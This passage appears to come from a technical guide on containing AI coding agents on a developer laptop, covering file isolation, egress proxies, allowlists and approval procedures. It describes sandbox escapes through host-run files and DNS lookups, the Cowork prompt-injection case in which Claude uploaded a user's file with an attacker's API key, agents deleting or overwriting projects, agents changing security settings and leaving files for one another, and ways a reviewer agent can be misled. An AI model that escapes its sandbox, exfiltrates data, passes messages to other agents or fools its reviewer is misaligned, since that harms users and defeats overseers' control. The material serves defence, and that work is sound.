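The no-delete mode doesn't by itself stop an agent from replacing a file's contents, and Zhong and colleagues found slightly more harmful overwrites than deletions. Some agents cut files to zero bytes or replaced working code with placeholders. The mode suits documents better than code, because builds routinely delete temporary files. An operator who finds the restriction annoying may remove it. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

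### Copy-on-write storage

Copy-on-write storage lets the agent work on what looks like the real folder without changing it. The agent reads unchanged files from the original folder. When it first writes to a file, the system makes a private copy and uses that copy for later reads and writes. At the end, the developer can apply the changes to the real folder or discard them.

*Aegis OS* (2026), which skips bulky folders such as installed libraries, reports cloning workspaces of 100 to 1,000 files on macOS in 0.71 to 6.28 milliseconds. The clones need extra disk space only for files that change. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) uses the same principle to keep several lines of work apart, and notes that worktrees duplicate every working file and handle large binary files poorly. Sandlock can also capture an agent's writes and let the operator preview them before committing them, discarding them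 or keeping them for inspection.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that extends the method beyond the project to every file the agent can reach. It holds all changes in a staging area, and only the user can commit them. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agents took the changes to be part of the job, but the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them.

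The 8 successes depended on the agents trying to repair the damage, so they provide little evidence about containing an untrusted model. The staging area is more relevant to containment because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. YoloFS also blocks reads of the home folder until the user decides whether to allow them, which reintroduces the weaknesses of operator consent for the most sensitive files.

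Git is a poor substitute for this kind of storage. It doesn't record ignored files or anything outside the repository, and an agent that can write to the .git folder can destroy the history meant for recovery. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes how Cline, a coding agent that runs in an editor, partly addresses this by saving the state of the files to a separate Git repository after each tool call. This helps with accidental damage, but the agent still changes the real files, and it can destroy the saved copies too if it can write to the place where Cline stores them.

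### Resolving links before checking a path

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. If a link in the workspace points to the cloud credentials file, a program that opens the link gets the credentials. A check based only on the link's own location would allow this, because the link is inside the permitted folder.

Anthropic therefore advises developers of such tools to resolve links before they validate a path. The program should check that the final target is inside the permitted folder. It also has to open the same file it checked, since the agent could change the link between the two steps. Sandlock avoids this race by having the kernel enforce path rules when a file is accessed.

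In a microVM, a guest program that follows such a link normally reaches a path in the guest, where the developer's credentials don't exist. The link is still dangerous if a program on the host follows it, such as a backup tool or a file-reading tool that the harness runs there.

### Keeping the home folder and control sockets out

Many programs fail without a home folder, so *Metal Sandbox* (2026), a system for running coding agents on Macs, gives each agent session a private directory that programs use as the home folder. Compilers and other development tools stay available, but the agent can't read the rest of the real home folder or write to other sessions' workspaces.

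A private home directory also protects the files that programs on the host load automatically. NVIDIA lists shell start-up files, Git settings that could redirect data to an attacker, and folders of personal programs, where a harmful copy of Python could take the place of the real one.

Unix sockets need their own rules. They look like files, but a program that connects to one communicates with another program and can use that program's authority. The SSH agent's socket lets a program sign in with the developer's keys. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively grants access to the host, because Docker can start containers that include host folders. Making the socket read-only doesn't help, since a program can send requests through it without changing the file.

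On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, so the developer should check that it is installed. Docker commands don't work in the built-in sandbox, and Anthropic's troubleshooting advice is to exclude them from it. They then run on the host, which gives the agent another way out of the sandbox. If the web shop's tests need a database container, running Docker inside the microVM is safer.

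### Workspace files that the host later runs

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) found that agents in several popular coding tools could get around their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran or relied on.

Let W be the files the agent can write, and T the files that programs on the host will run or obey. Any file in both sets gives the agent some of the host's authority, so it adds to A, the set of actions open to the agent. The goal is

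W ∩ T = ∅.

The developer can take files out of W by making them read-only, or out of T by preventing host programs from using them. The table shows which approach fits each common case.

| Files | Host program that may act on them | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and settings | Git, or an editor that calls Git in the background | Make them read-only in a shared checkout, and never run the host's Git inside the agent's clone |
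| Agent settings, hooks and MCP configuration | The harness, when it next starts | Make them read-only, with no approval that can unlock them |
| Editor tasks and project settings | The editor, sometimes soon after opening the folder | Make them read-only, or run the editor's tools inside the boundary |
| Build scripts, library lists and tests | The developer's build and test tools | Review the changes and run them inside the boundary |
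| Installed libraries | Build tools and editor extensions | Discard the agent's copies and install clean ones |

Products protect some of these paths. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default keeps the .git, .agents and .codex folders in a writable workspace, and their contents, read-only. If .git is a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. OpenAI says it protects .agents and .codex when they exist, so a developer who shares a live checkout should create both in advance. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings files.

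NVIDIA goes further and says that only the user should be able to change the agent's configuration, by editing it directly. This is sensible because the configuration can include the rules that restrict the agent. In several of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents changed the editor's security settings in projects where the harness allowed all writes.

Build scripts and tests can't be read-only, because changing them is part of the agent's work, so the developer has to review those changes. OpenAI recommends starting from a clean Git state, which makes the agent's edits easy to isolate, and moving those edits as patches. But a normal Git comparison doesn't show ignored files, so a careful review of the source code could miss a tampered library in the installed packages. The developer should therefore reinstall libraries instead of copying the agent's.

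Review can also miss a well-hidden change. The web-shop developer should therefore run the tests and the development version of the shop inside the microVM as well, and avoid opening the agent's folder in a trusted editor on the host. If the Git host has a build service that runs each new branch on arrival, that service also executes agent-written files, so it shouldn't have production secrets when it tests the agent's branches.

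### State that outlives a session

Coding agents increasingly keep information between sessions. Harnesses automatically load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md from a project. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex keeps its own memory across sessions, and that nine of the eleven harnesses they examined support skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that may include scripts. Hermes agents can write their own skills.

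If a planted instruction reaches any of these files, the harness loads it every time it starts. Anthropic expects this kind of attack to become more important as agents keep more state. A single poisoned web page could then influence the agent's work weeks later, perhaps in a session where it has better credentials or looser limits.

Deleting the sandbox doesn't necessarily remove such state. The original Cowork design shared Claude's settings folder on the host with the virtual machine, so files there could remain after the virtual machine was deleted. OpenAI's example development container for Codex likewise keeps the command history and Codex configuration in persistent storage. The developer needs to know which folders survive a rebuild and clear or inspect them separately.

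Old sandboxes also collect code, cached credentials and private data from earlier projects. NVIDIA recommends using a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. Rebuilding for each task is practical for the web shop if the developer prepares an image that has the usual tools installed and that the agent has never used.

Some state is worth keeping, such as instruction files, which the developer can store in the repository, edit personally and make read-only for the agent. Automatic memory is harder to check, so it is best to switch it off or delete it with the sandbox. If an agent does something unexplained, or has read material that turns out to be hostile, the developer should save whatever an investigation needs and then immediately discard all of the agent's writable state.

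### File permissions for the example laptop

The permissions below are for an agent that runs entirely in a microVM. The agent pushes its work to the Git host as a branch, using its one-hour token, so it doesn't need a writable folder on the laptop.

| Folder or file | Permission | Reason | What the agent can still ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own checkout | Not shared | It holds uncommitted work and the .env file | Nothing directly, but the developer may merge harmful code |
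| Bare copy of the repository | Read-only | The agent needs the code and its history | The secrecy of the code and of any password in the history |
| Agent's clone in the microVM | Read and write | The agent does its work here | Any work it hasn't pushed, and the quality of the code |
| Agent settings and instruction files | Read-only | The harness obeys them at every start | Nothing, though it can read them |
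| Product photos and design files | Read-only | The agent may need them for reference | Their secrecy, if they are unpublished |
| Agent's private home, temporary files and package cache | Read and write, then deleted after each task | Development tools need somewhere to write | Everything in them, including the libraries used in later tests |
| Developer's home folder, including the SSH key, cloud credentials and browser profile | Not shared | A leak could cause a loss above L | Nothing through file access |
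| SSH-agent and Docker sockets | Not shared | They carry the authority of programs on the host | Nothing through these services |

If the work requires a process sandbox on the host, the developer can aim for the same permissions but has to create them with rules. The sandbox should deny access to the real home folder, re-allow only the agent's clone, and block the sockets. Codex also includes shared temporary folders such as /tmp in the writable workspace. Giving each session a private temporary folder keeps the agent from changing files that other programs on the laptop are using.

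## Limiting where the agent can send data

Limits on file access can't stop the agent from sending outsiders the files it is allowed to read. On the example laptop, those include the web shop's code, its history and the unpublished product photos. NVIDIA warns that unrestricted network access also lets an attacker connect to the agent's environment, operate it directly and look for weaknesses in its other controls.

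Network limits don't replace file limits either. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete uncommitted work in a checkout it can write to, or regain network access by changing a program the host runs. Anthropic therefore advises operators who loosen one kind of limit to check that the change doesn't undo the other.

### Following one request out of the sandbox

Suppose the web shop's build needs a library from the package registry. The build tool has the registry's name but not its numeric address, so it queries a DNS resolver, a server that looks up addresses by name. If the resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that name.

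A DNS resolver receives the name a program looks up, but not the data the program then sends to that address. The name can itself contain leaked data, because the owner of a domain can run the server that answers queries for every name under it. A firewall that blocks web traffic but permits any lookup therefore leaves a small channel open. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated resolvers. Those resolvers also need a list of permitted names, since even a trustworthy resolver will normally forward a query for any name.

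In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions through a gap in name-lookup filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then restricted lookups to a limited list and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the breach. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

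On a laptop, the agent doesn't need to look up outside hostnames. The build tool can give the registry's hostname to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy can look it up.

For an encrypted connection, the build tool sends the proxy a hostname and port, and the proxy opens a tunnel to that destination. The proxy can record the hostname, the port, the time and the amount of data, but the encryption hides which file the tool requests, whether it is downloading or uploading, and whose credentials it uses.

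The proxy then compares the name with its allowlist. In Codex's optional network proxy, a plain entry matches one host, a wildcard entry matches a group of subdomains, and deny rules override allow rules. This check's weakness is that the sandboxed program supplies the name. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one, for example when both use the same hosting infrastructure. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't reliably detect the mismatch.

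The owner of a permitted domain name could also point it at a private address, such as that of the developer's router or a test database on the local network. OpenAI says Codex's proxy blocks local and private addresses by default, even when the name is on the allowlist, and refuses the connection if the lookup fails.

OpenAI describes this check as best-effort because the answer to a lookup can change between the check and the connection. Complete protection would require the proxy to connect to the same address it checked. Where hostile name servers are a concern, OpenAI recommends adding another limit at a lower layer. A firewall rule that blocks private addresses would do this.

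The proxy on the laptop can identify the request as coming from the sandbox but can't read it. The registry is the first point after the build tool where the request is readable. It can identify the account and the operation, but not whether the agent or the developer sent the request. Anthropic reports the same problem with its own servers, which can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

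### Making the control the only way out

These checks apply only to traffic that goes through the proxy. Programs can ignore the proxy variables, as the first Windows sandbox for Codex showed. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript outside a browser, whose built-in `fetch` ignores them by default. The sandbox should therefore have no other route to the network, so that a program that tries to bypass the proxy fails to connect.

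Anthropic describes how to route an agent's traffic through a proxy on the host, using either a container or a virtual machine. The container starts with no external network, and the operator gives it a Unix socket that leads to the proxy. The virtual machine has no external network interface and reaches the proxy over vsock, a direct channel between guest and host. If the proxy crashes, the agent loses its only connection to the external network.

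In Codex, one setting gives commands network access and another makes them use the filtering proxy. Turning on only the network setting gives commands unrestricted access, while turning on only the proxy setting leaves them offline.

Some tools can send data out without using the sandbox's network. Claude Code's sandbox domain list covers shell commands, while its web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules. A remote MCP server receives whatever the agent puts in a tool call, and a web search sends out the text of the query. By default, Codex answers searches from an index OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions and should also keep the query from reaching an attacker's website.

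Port forwarding is easy to overlook because the connection starts on the host. When the developer previews the shop, a port on the laptop might forward the browser's requests to the web server in the microVM. The agent's egress proxy doesn't handle this traffic. Code in the preview page runs in the developer's browser, which has ordinary internet access, so the code could send data from the page to another site. A browser inside the microVM closes this route because its traffic has to go through the agent's proxy.

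Forwarding in the other direction gives the agent access to a service on the host, such as a database. The developer should treat that service as another destination and allow only the exact address and port the work needs. Codex supports exceptions for a single local address without opening the whole local network.

### Comparing the network limits

The main options differ in how much of a request they can examine.

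| Limit | What it can decide on | What can still go wrong | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, since it blocks every connection | Data can leave through tools outside the limit, or through files the host later runs | Downloads, remote tests and web pages don't work |
| Allowlisting proxy | The requested name and port | The agent can misuse an allowed service, or may reach another site by naming an allowed one | Someone has to maintain the list, and some tools need extra settings |
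| Firewall on the agent's account or VM | Address, port and the account or VM that sent the traffic | It can't distinguish websites that share an address | Addresses change, and setting the rules usually requires administrator rights |
| Inspecting proxy | The complete request, including the operation and the credential | Data can hide inside a request that the rules permit | Tools have to trust the proxy's certificates, and someone has to write rules for each service |

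Blocking all network access works for shell commands if the harness runs outside the sandbox and contacts the model itself. On the example laptop, the whole agent runs inside a microVM and needs to reach the model's provider, so the strictest workable policy is to allow only that connection.

A firewall is most useful for forcing the agent's traffic through the proxy. It can restrict the agent's account or VM to the proxy's address, while the proxy decides which domain names to allow. OpenAI's example development container for Codex instead puts the allowlist in the firewall. This also covers programs that ignore proxy settings, but the firewall can't allow some functions of a service and block others.

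An inspecting proxy can make that choice because it decrypts traffic, as some credential proxies do. Decryption requires certificates that can break tools. Anthropic notes that some tools written in Go may fail certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. It usually suggests running them outside the sandbox, but for setups with an inspecting proxy, it instead offers a setting that weakens network isolation.

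Hostile code can also attack the proxy itself. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that malicious data could let attackers run code on affected systems, including some that use Envoy. Envoy is one of the proxies Anthropic suggests for containing agents. Updated versions of Brotli are available. A proxy on the laptop should run under its own restricted account, so that a flaw like this doesn't give the attacker the developer's permissions.

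### How files left Cowork through Anthropic's own API

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated how files could leave Cowork's virtual machine. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and then gives Claude a document found online. The document contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key.

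Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a file from the folder to Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key. The file was a loan estimate with financial details and partial social security numbers. It arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The user did not have to approve any of this.

Cowork blocked connections to almost all domains but allowed api.anthropic.com because the product can't work without it. Willison (2026) points out that the list of allowed domains was meant to help protect users from data theft.

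The virtual machine exposed only the folder the user had chosen. The egress proxy allowed the request because its destination was permitted. Anthropic's service accepted the key as valid and stored the file in the key's account. No component checked whether the key belonged to the Cowork session that sent the request.

PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which is more resistant to prompt injection, also sent out customer records through the same service. PromptArmor doesn't report a success rate, so the tests show that the route worked but not how often a model would follow such instructions.

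Anthropic presents the case as a risk it missed. But PromptArmor says the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in the claude.ai chat service before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. If so, Anthropic released Cowork, which can access files on users' own computers, with a weakness it already knew about.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so an upload with any other key now fails. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site, since this could give the agent an indirect connection to that site.

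Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't identify where a request came from. But an agent that gains full control of the virtual machine could tamper with a proxy running there. A proxy on the host with a separate connection to each virtual machine would also be able to identify which session sent a request, and it would be better protected. An operator building a similar control should probably put it on the host.

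### What an allowed domain grants

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now considers an entry a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. Let F(d) be all the operations that the agent could perform at domain d, with any credential it might hold or find. The allowlist then grants

G = ⋃ F(d), taken over every allowed domain d.

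An agent can use every operation offered by the domains it is allowed to reach, even if its task needs only a few of them. Removing a domain from the allowed list blocks all of that domain's operations. Anthropic's fix kept api.anthropic.com on the list but blocked operations under other people's accounts.

The same test applies to other allowlists. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's internal rules for coding agents. The published example automatically allows Microsoft's login page and every subdomain of openai.com, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also restricts web searches to OpenAI's cached index. OpenAI logs the proxy's decisions.

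The openai.com entry covers OpenAI's own API, so it raises the same question as the Cowork case. OpenAI ties Codex's login to its company account, but that setting appears to control how Codex signs in, not which API key a shell command may send. The published rules do not check that key. OpenAI may check it elsewhere, but another company that copied the example would need to add its own check.

Blocking pastebin.com stops one convenient way to publish data, but it adds little protection if an allowed site accepts public posts. Claude Code's documentation warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out.

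### An allowlist for the example laptop

The web shop's agent needs three services. The last column of the table replaces direct access to each one with something narrower.

| Service | What the task needs | What else the domain may permit | Narrower substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Send prompts and receive answers | Upload files to another account, or have the provider's servers contact other sites | A proxy on the host that accepts only model requests and adds the developer's key |
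| Git host | Read the web-shop repository and push working branches | Push to a stranger's repository, publish code or post public comments | A Git proxy on the host that is fixed to the one repository |
| Package registry | Download the library versions that the project lists | Publish a package containing the shop's code, or download any other package | A read-only copy of the listed packages |

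Claude Code has a setting that sends model API requests to an address the operator chooses. The requests can travel unencrypted to a local proxy, which checks them, replaces any key with the developer's own, and forwards them to Anthropic over an encrypted connection. The microVM then doesn't need access to api.anthropic.com. The setting covers only model requests, so without that access, other features that contact Anthropic may stop working.

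The restricted proxy can't stop prompts from disclosing code to the model's provider, but it keeps that disclosure within the developer's own account. It should also refuse request options that make the provider's servers fetch web pages.

For the Git host, Anthropic suggests giving the agent a tool that sends requests to a proxy on the host machine, where the proxy adds the credential. The proxy makes its own encrypted connection to the Git host, so it doesn't have to decrypt the agent's traffic. It should hold the one-hour token for the web-shop repository and fill in the repository's address itself. If the agent could choose the address, it could send the code to another repository.

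A push can also start the Git host's build service, which often has unrestricted internet access. The agent could push code that sends the repository to an outside server during the build, without making a forbidden connection from the laptop. The developer should turn off automatic builds for the agent's branches or run them without internet access until someone has reviewed the code.

The Hugging Face incident shows why a package registry mirror needs careful limits. The package service that failed there was a mirror that supplied copies of public packages. According to OpenAI, agents had earlier used the mirror's shared login to leave files for one another. They didn't need a software flaw to do this because the login had write access.

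OpenAI has since isolated, restricted or replaced such supporting services. It has also put two independent layers of network limits around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. A mirror that can contact the internet is part of the egress boundary, even if the agent can contact only the mirror.

On a single laptop, the developer can download the listed packages in advance and give the microVM a read-only folder containing them, instead of running a mirror. The folder can't store the agent's messages or make outside connections. The agent's allowlist then contains only the model proxy and the Git proxy, both on the laptop.

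### Why a limit on volume doesn't protect keys

An operator might also limit how much data the agent can send each day. Suppose the limit is 1 MB, or 1,000,000 bytes, and a typical access key is 40 bytes long. The agent could send

1,000,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000 keys per day.

The example laptop holds perhaps a dozen keys. A daily limit on outgoing data would have to be below 40 bytes to stop the agent from sending even one of them, which is too small for an ordinary web request. A limit of 1 MB a day would still slow the theft of large files. At that rate, a 2 GB copy of the customer database would take 2,000 days to send, or less if the agent compressed it first.

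OpenAI's new defences include detecting unusual volumes of data. This can reveal a bulk transfer, but protecting keys requires keeping them out of the agent's environment and restricting where it can send data.

### Installing libraries before the agent starts

Strict network limits slow developers down. Builds fail when a tool contacts a site that isn't on the allowlist, and the error may not show which site was blocked. Claude Code starts with no allowed domains for sandboxed commands and prompts the operator when a command needs a new one. Frequent prompts bring back the approval fatigue that the sandbox was meant to reduce. A short, well-chosen allowlist reduces these interruptions, but every extra domain adds to what the agent can do.

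Installing libraries is a large part of the problem, because a web project can depend on hundreds of packages. Codex's cloud service installs them in a separate setup phase that has network access. Before the agent starts, the service removes any secrets the developer configured for setup. The agent then runs offline by default.

The web-shop developer can do the same with two microVMs:

1. **Prepare the libraries.** A clean microVM receives only the reviewed list of packages and their exact versions. It can contact the registry but has no source code, customer data or Git token.
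2. **Save the result.** The developer saves the installed libraries in a read-only image and deletes the microVM.
3. **Start the agent.** A new microVM combines that image with the agent's clone of the repository. It can reach the model proxy and the Git proxy but not the registry.

This arrangement separates third-party installation scripts from the shop's code. A harmful script in the first microVM can contact the registry but has nothing valuable to send. It could still tamper with the libraries it installs, which would run alongside the shop's code in the agent's microVM, but they would have no direct route from there to an outside server.

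Codex's cloud service is less strict in one respect, because secrets are present during setup, when package scripts may run with network access. Removing the secrets afterwards keeps them from the agent, but a script may already have sent them elsewhere. If the web shop uses private packages, the only secret in the setup microVM should be a read-only token for those packages.

The developer also has to keep the agent from controlling the setup phase. If the agent changes the package list or an installation script, and the next setup uses it automatically, the agent's code will run with network access that the agent doesn't have. The setup should therefore use the versions of these files that the developer last reviewed.

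If the agent needs another library during a task, it can add the name to the project's package list and stop. The developer checks the change, rebuilds the image and restarts the agent. This may take several minutes, which would be tiresome in a new project whose libraries change every hour. The web shop's libraries probably change much less often, so most of the agent's sessions can start from an existing image and don't need the registry.

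## Deciding who may grant exceptions, and how

Even well-chosen limits will sometimes block something the agent needs. A library may come from a host that isn't on the allowlist, a design file may be in an unshared folder, or a test may need a program that doesn't run in the sandbox. If operators have no orderly way to grant a single exception, they will probably loosen the limits permanently or switch them off.

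### The component that can lift a limit

Any component that can grant an exception is part of the boundary, because an agent that deceives it gets the same result as one that breaks out. Let A₀ be the actions that the limits allow as they stand, and let G be all the actions that the component is able to permit. If the agent can influence the component's decisions, the set of actions to plan for is

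A = A₀ ∪ G.

G includes everything the component could permit, even if it rarely does so. A component that can run any command with the operator's permissions adds to G everything the operator's account can do, while one that can only open a named host for downloads adds much less.

In Claude Code, once the operator approves a command, a process outside the sandbox can run it without the sandbox's restrictions, so G is as large as the operator's own permissions. In Cowork's first design, no component had the authority to grant an exception, so G was empty.

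An operator can move existing harnesses towards the second design. Setting Claude Code's `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the agent from requesting unsandboxed runs, but any command on the `excludedCommands` list still runs outside the sandbox. For example, Anthropic suggests using that list for Windows programs started from the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Each entry is a permanent exception, so the list should be short or empty.

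In Codex, the approval policy and the sandbox are separate settings. If the operator keeps the sandbox on and sets the approval policy to `never`, a blocked command fails without a prompt that someone could be persuaded to approve. This is stricter than answering prompts, provided that no saved rule lets commands run outside the sandbox. The dangerous option turns off both approvals and the sandbox. The operator can also set Codex to show prompts for some kinds of request and automatically reject others.

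### A procedure for one exception

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains most of the rules that such a procedure needs. Six government agencies wrote it together, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On a workstation, the procedure could work as follows:

1. **The agent makes a request and stops.** It writes down what it needs in its own workspace and has no command that changes a limit. The agencies say that agents must not modify their own privileges, and that designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval.
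2. **A program outside the boundary shows the request to the operator.** It displays facts it can verify, such as the exact hostname or a folder's real location. It shows the agent's explanation separately, as untrusted text, because a hostile agent would write a convincing one.
3. **The request names one resource, one operation, one purpose and an end time.** A web developer can judge "download version 4.2 of this library from this host within the next hour", but not "allow network access". The agencies likewise limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed.
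4. **A policy that the agent can't edit checks the request first.** It refuses anything that no approval may unlock, such as access to the SSH key, and passes only the rest to the operator.
5. **The program records the grant where the agent can't change it.** The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and a person to review any request to delete them.
6. **The program withdraws the grant when the task ends or the time runs out.** It also closes connections that are still open. Otherwise, a proxy that checks permission only when a connection starts could let that connection outlast the grant.

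The agencies illustrate the danger of relying on old permissions with an invented customer-support agent. The agent checks its authority once, at start-up, and keeps relying on that result after an attacker compromises one of its components. The attacker can then use account functions that should have required a new check. The agencies recommend that a central service verify authorisation for every request. On a laptop, the egress proxy can do this for network access.

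Some decisions don't need a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's cloud sessions use a proxy outside the sandbox to check that a Git push goes only to the configured branch before adding the real access token. The proxy blocks a push to any other branch, whatever reason the agent gives.

The agencies' guidance has limits as a standard for one developer. It includes no measurements of how well its controls work, and it is written for organisations that can run central identity services. It also lists network egress among the actions that may need human approval. If every connection needed approval, the operator would soon grant it by habit, so approving egress by hand works only when fixed rules already cover routine traffic.

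The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Letting an agent reach the web shop's live customer records would go against this advice. The developer can come much closer to following it by removing the cloud credentials and using the test copy with invented customers.

### Why an approval should cover one action

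NVIDIA holds that approving an action once and then letting it run repeatedly is not an adequate control for actions that break isolation. Its example is a shell start-up file, which the developer's terminal runs every time it opens. The developer might reasonably let the agent add one harmless line. If the harness reuses that approval, a later prompt injection can make the agent add hostile code to the same file without the developer being asked again. The code would run outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions.

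If the system remembers an approval for one edit, that approval also covers a later, different edit to the same file, because it records only the file. NVIDIA therefore requires fresh confirmation each time.

This rule allows some standing permissions. NVIDIA also accepts allowlists for specific operations, such as reading a particular SSH key. An allowlist entry also lets an action run many times, but someone writes it deliberately, outside the agent's task, and can define it narrowly. Entries can become outdated, so the operator should review the list regularly and delete any that no current task uses.

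OpenAI is less strict and lets its staff approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The longer approval ends with the session, but a session may last for days, and the agent may read hostile text at any point in it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

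OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules, such as one for the exact command that runs a project's tests. Even this is too permissive for an untrusted model, because the agent can edit the tests. A rule that lets them run outside the sandbox therefore gives the agent's own code the developer's permissions. A command that executes files from the workspace should run inside the sandbox, no matter how narrow the rule that matches it.

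### How OpenAI handles exceptions internally

OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox on its employees' machines. A second agent, called Auto-review, rates the risk of each request to cross the sandbox boundary. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy permits them, high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical ones. If the review fails for technical reasons, the action doesn't run.

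Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. At the same rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would produce 72 prompts a day, and Anthropic found that the more prompts Claude Code users see, the less attention they pay to each one. NVIDIA's rule of fresh approval each time is therefore practical only when the sandbox covers nearly all the work. OpenAI similarly advises that if too many ordinary actions need review, the boundary should be changed so that they no longer cross it.

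OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the notation above, Auto-review leaves G unchanged. The reviewer can approve the same actions as the operator, so the worst case stays the same, although the average decision may be better.

The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review also sees tool outputs, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. These outputs give the reviewer useful evidence, but they can also contain text an attacker wrote to influence it. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

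Auto-review's override process is a good model for manual exceptions. When an operator overrides a denial, the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

OpenAI's published configuration is looser in other places. It makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, which on many laptops would include every project the developer has. It also lets Codex run some read-only commands outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that fetch data from Kubernetes. Kubernetes can store passwords and keys, so if the developer's account has permission to read them, such a command could return them to the agent. A company copying this example should first check what its developers' accounts can read.

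OpenAI logs approval decisions along with the user's prompts, tool results and the network proxy's decisions, so its security team can trace an approval to the request that led to it.

### Settings the operator can't override

Managed configuration lets an administrator set the harness's limits for other people. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which are only starting values. For example, a requirement can prohibit running without a sandbox. If a user's settings conflict with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. A user can change a managed default during a session, but Codex restores it at the next start.

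Command rules in the requirements can force a prompt or forbid a command, but they can't allow one. When several rules match, the strictest applies. An error in these rules may therefore block useful work, but it can't create a new exception.

The source of the policy also matters, because each has its own weaknesses.

| Source | Can the operator change it? | A gap to check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex requirements in a protected file on the machine | Only with administrator rights | On native Windows, bans on reading files don't cover shell commands |
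| Codex requirements from OpenAI's servers | Not through local settings | Codex starts without them if it has no valid saved copy and can't download them |
| Codex managed defaults | Yes, during a session | A long session can keep the weaker setting |
| Claude Code settings in a protected file on the machine | Only with administrator rights | If the operating system won't let Claude Code read the file, sessions start without its policies |
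| Claude Code settings from Anthropic's servers | Yes, on a device the company doesn't manage | By default, a first session can start before the settings arrive |

Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes the feature in the last row as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting until it has downloaded fresh settings. For stronger enforcement, Anthropic recommends software that manages the whole device.

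Administrators also need to lock lists that users can extend. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that developers can add their own entries to some allowlists unless a separate setting limits those lists to managed entries. Codex has a similar setting for network domains. Without these settings, an administrator may believe that a short allowlist is complete while each developer has a longer one.

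### What a developer can enforce on themselves

The developer who owns the example laptop is probably also its administrator, and can edit any policy file on it. In that case, managed configuration can still restrict the agent, as long as the agent has no administrator rights, but not the developer.

The personal configuration notes *Claude Code* describe a developer who keeps the policy in a project but installs a separate copy owned by the administrator account. A link to the project's file would have let any program running under the developer's account, including Claude Code, rewrite the policy. Other accounts still need permission to read the copy, or Claude Code will start without the policy.

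This protection fails if the developer's account can run administrator commands without a password, because the agent's commands may be able to do the same. It also covers only Claude Code, since other programs don't read that file. On the example laptop, the more important policy is the proxy's allowlist. It is on the host, so the agent can't edit it from the microVM, even with full administrator rights there.

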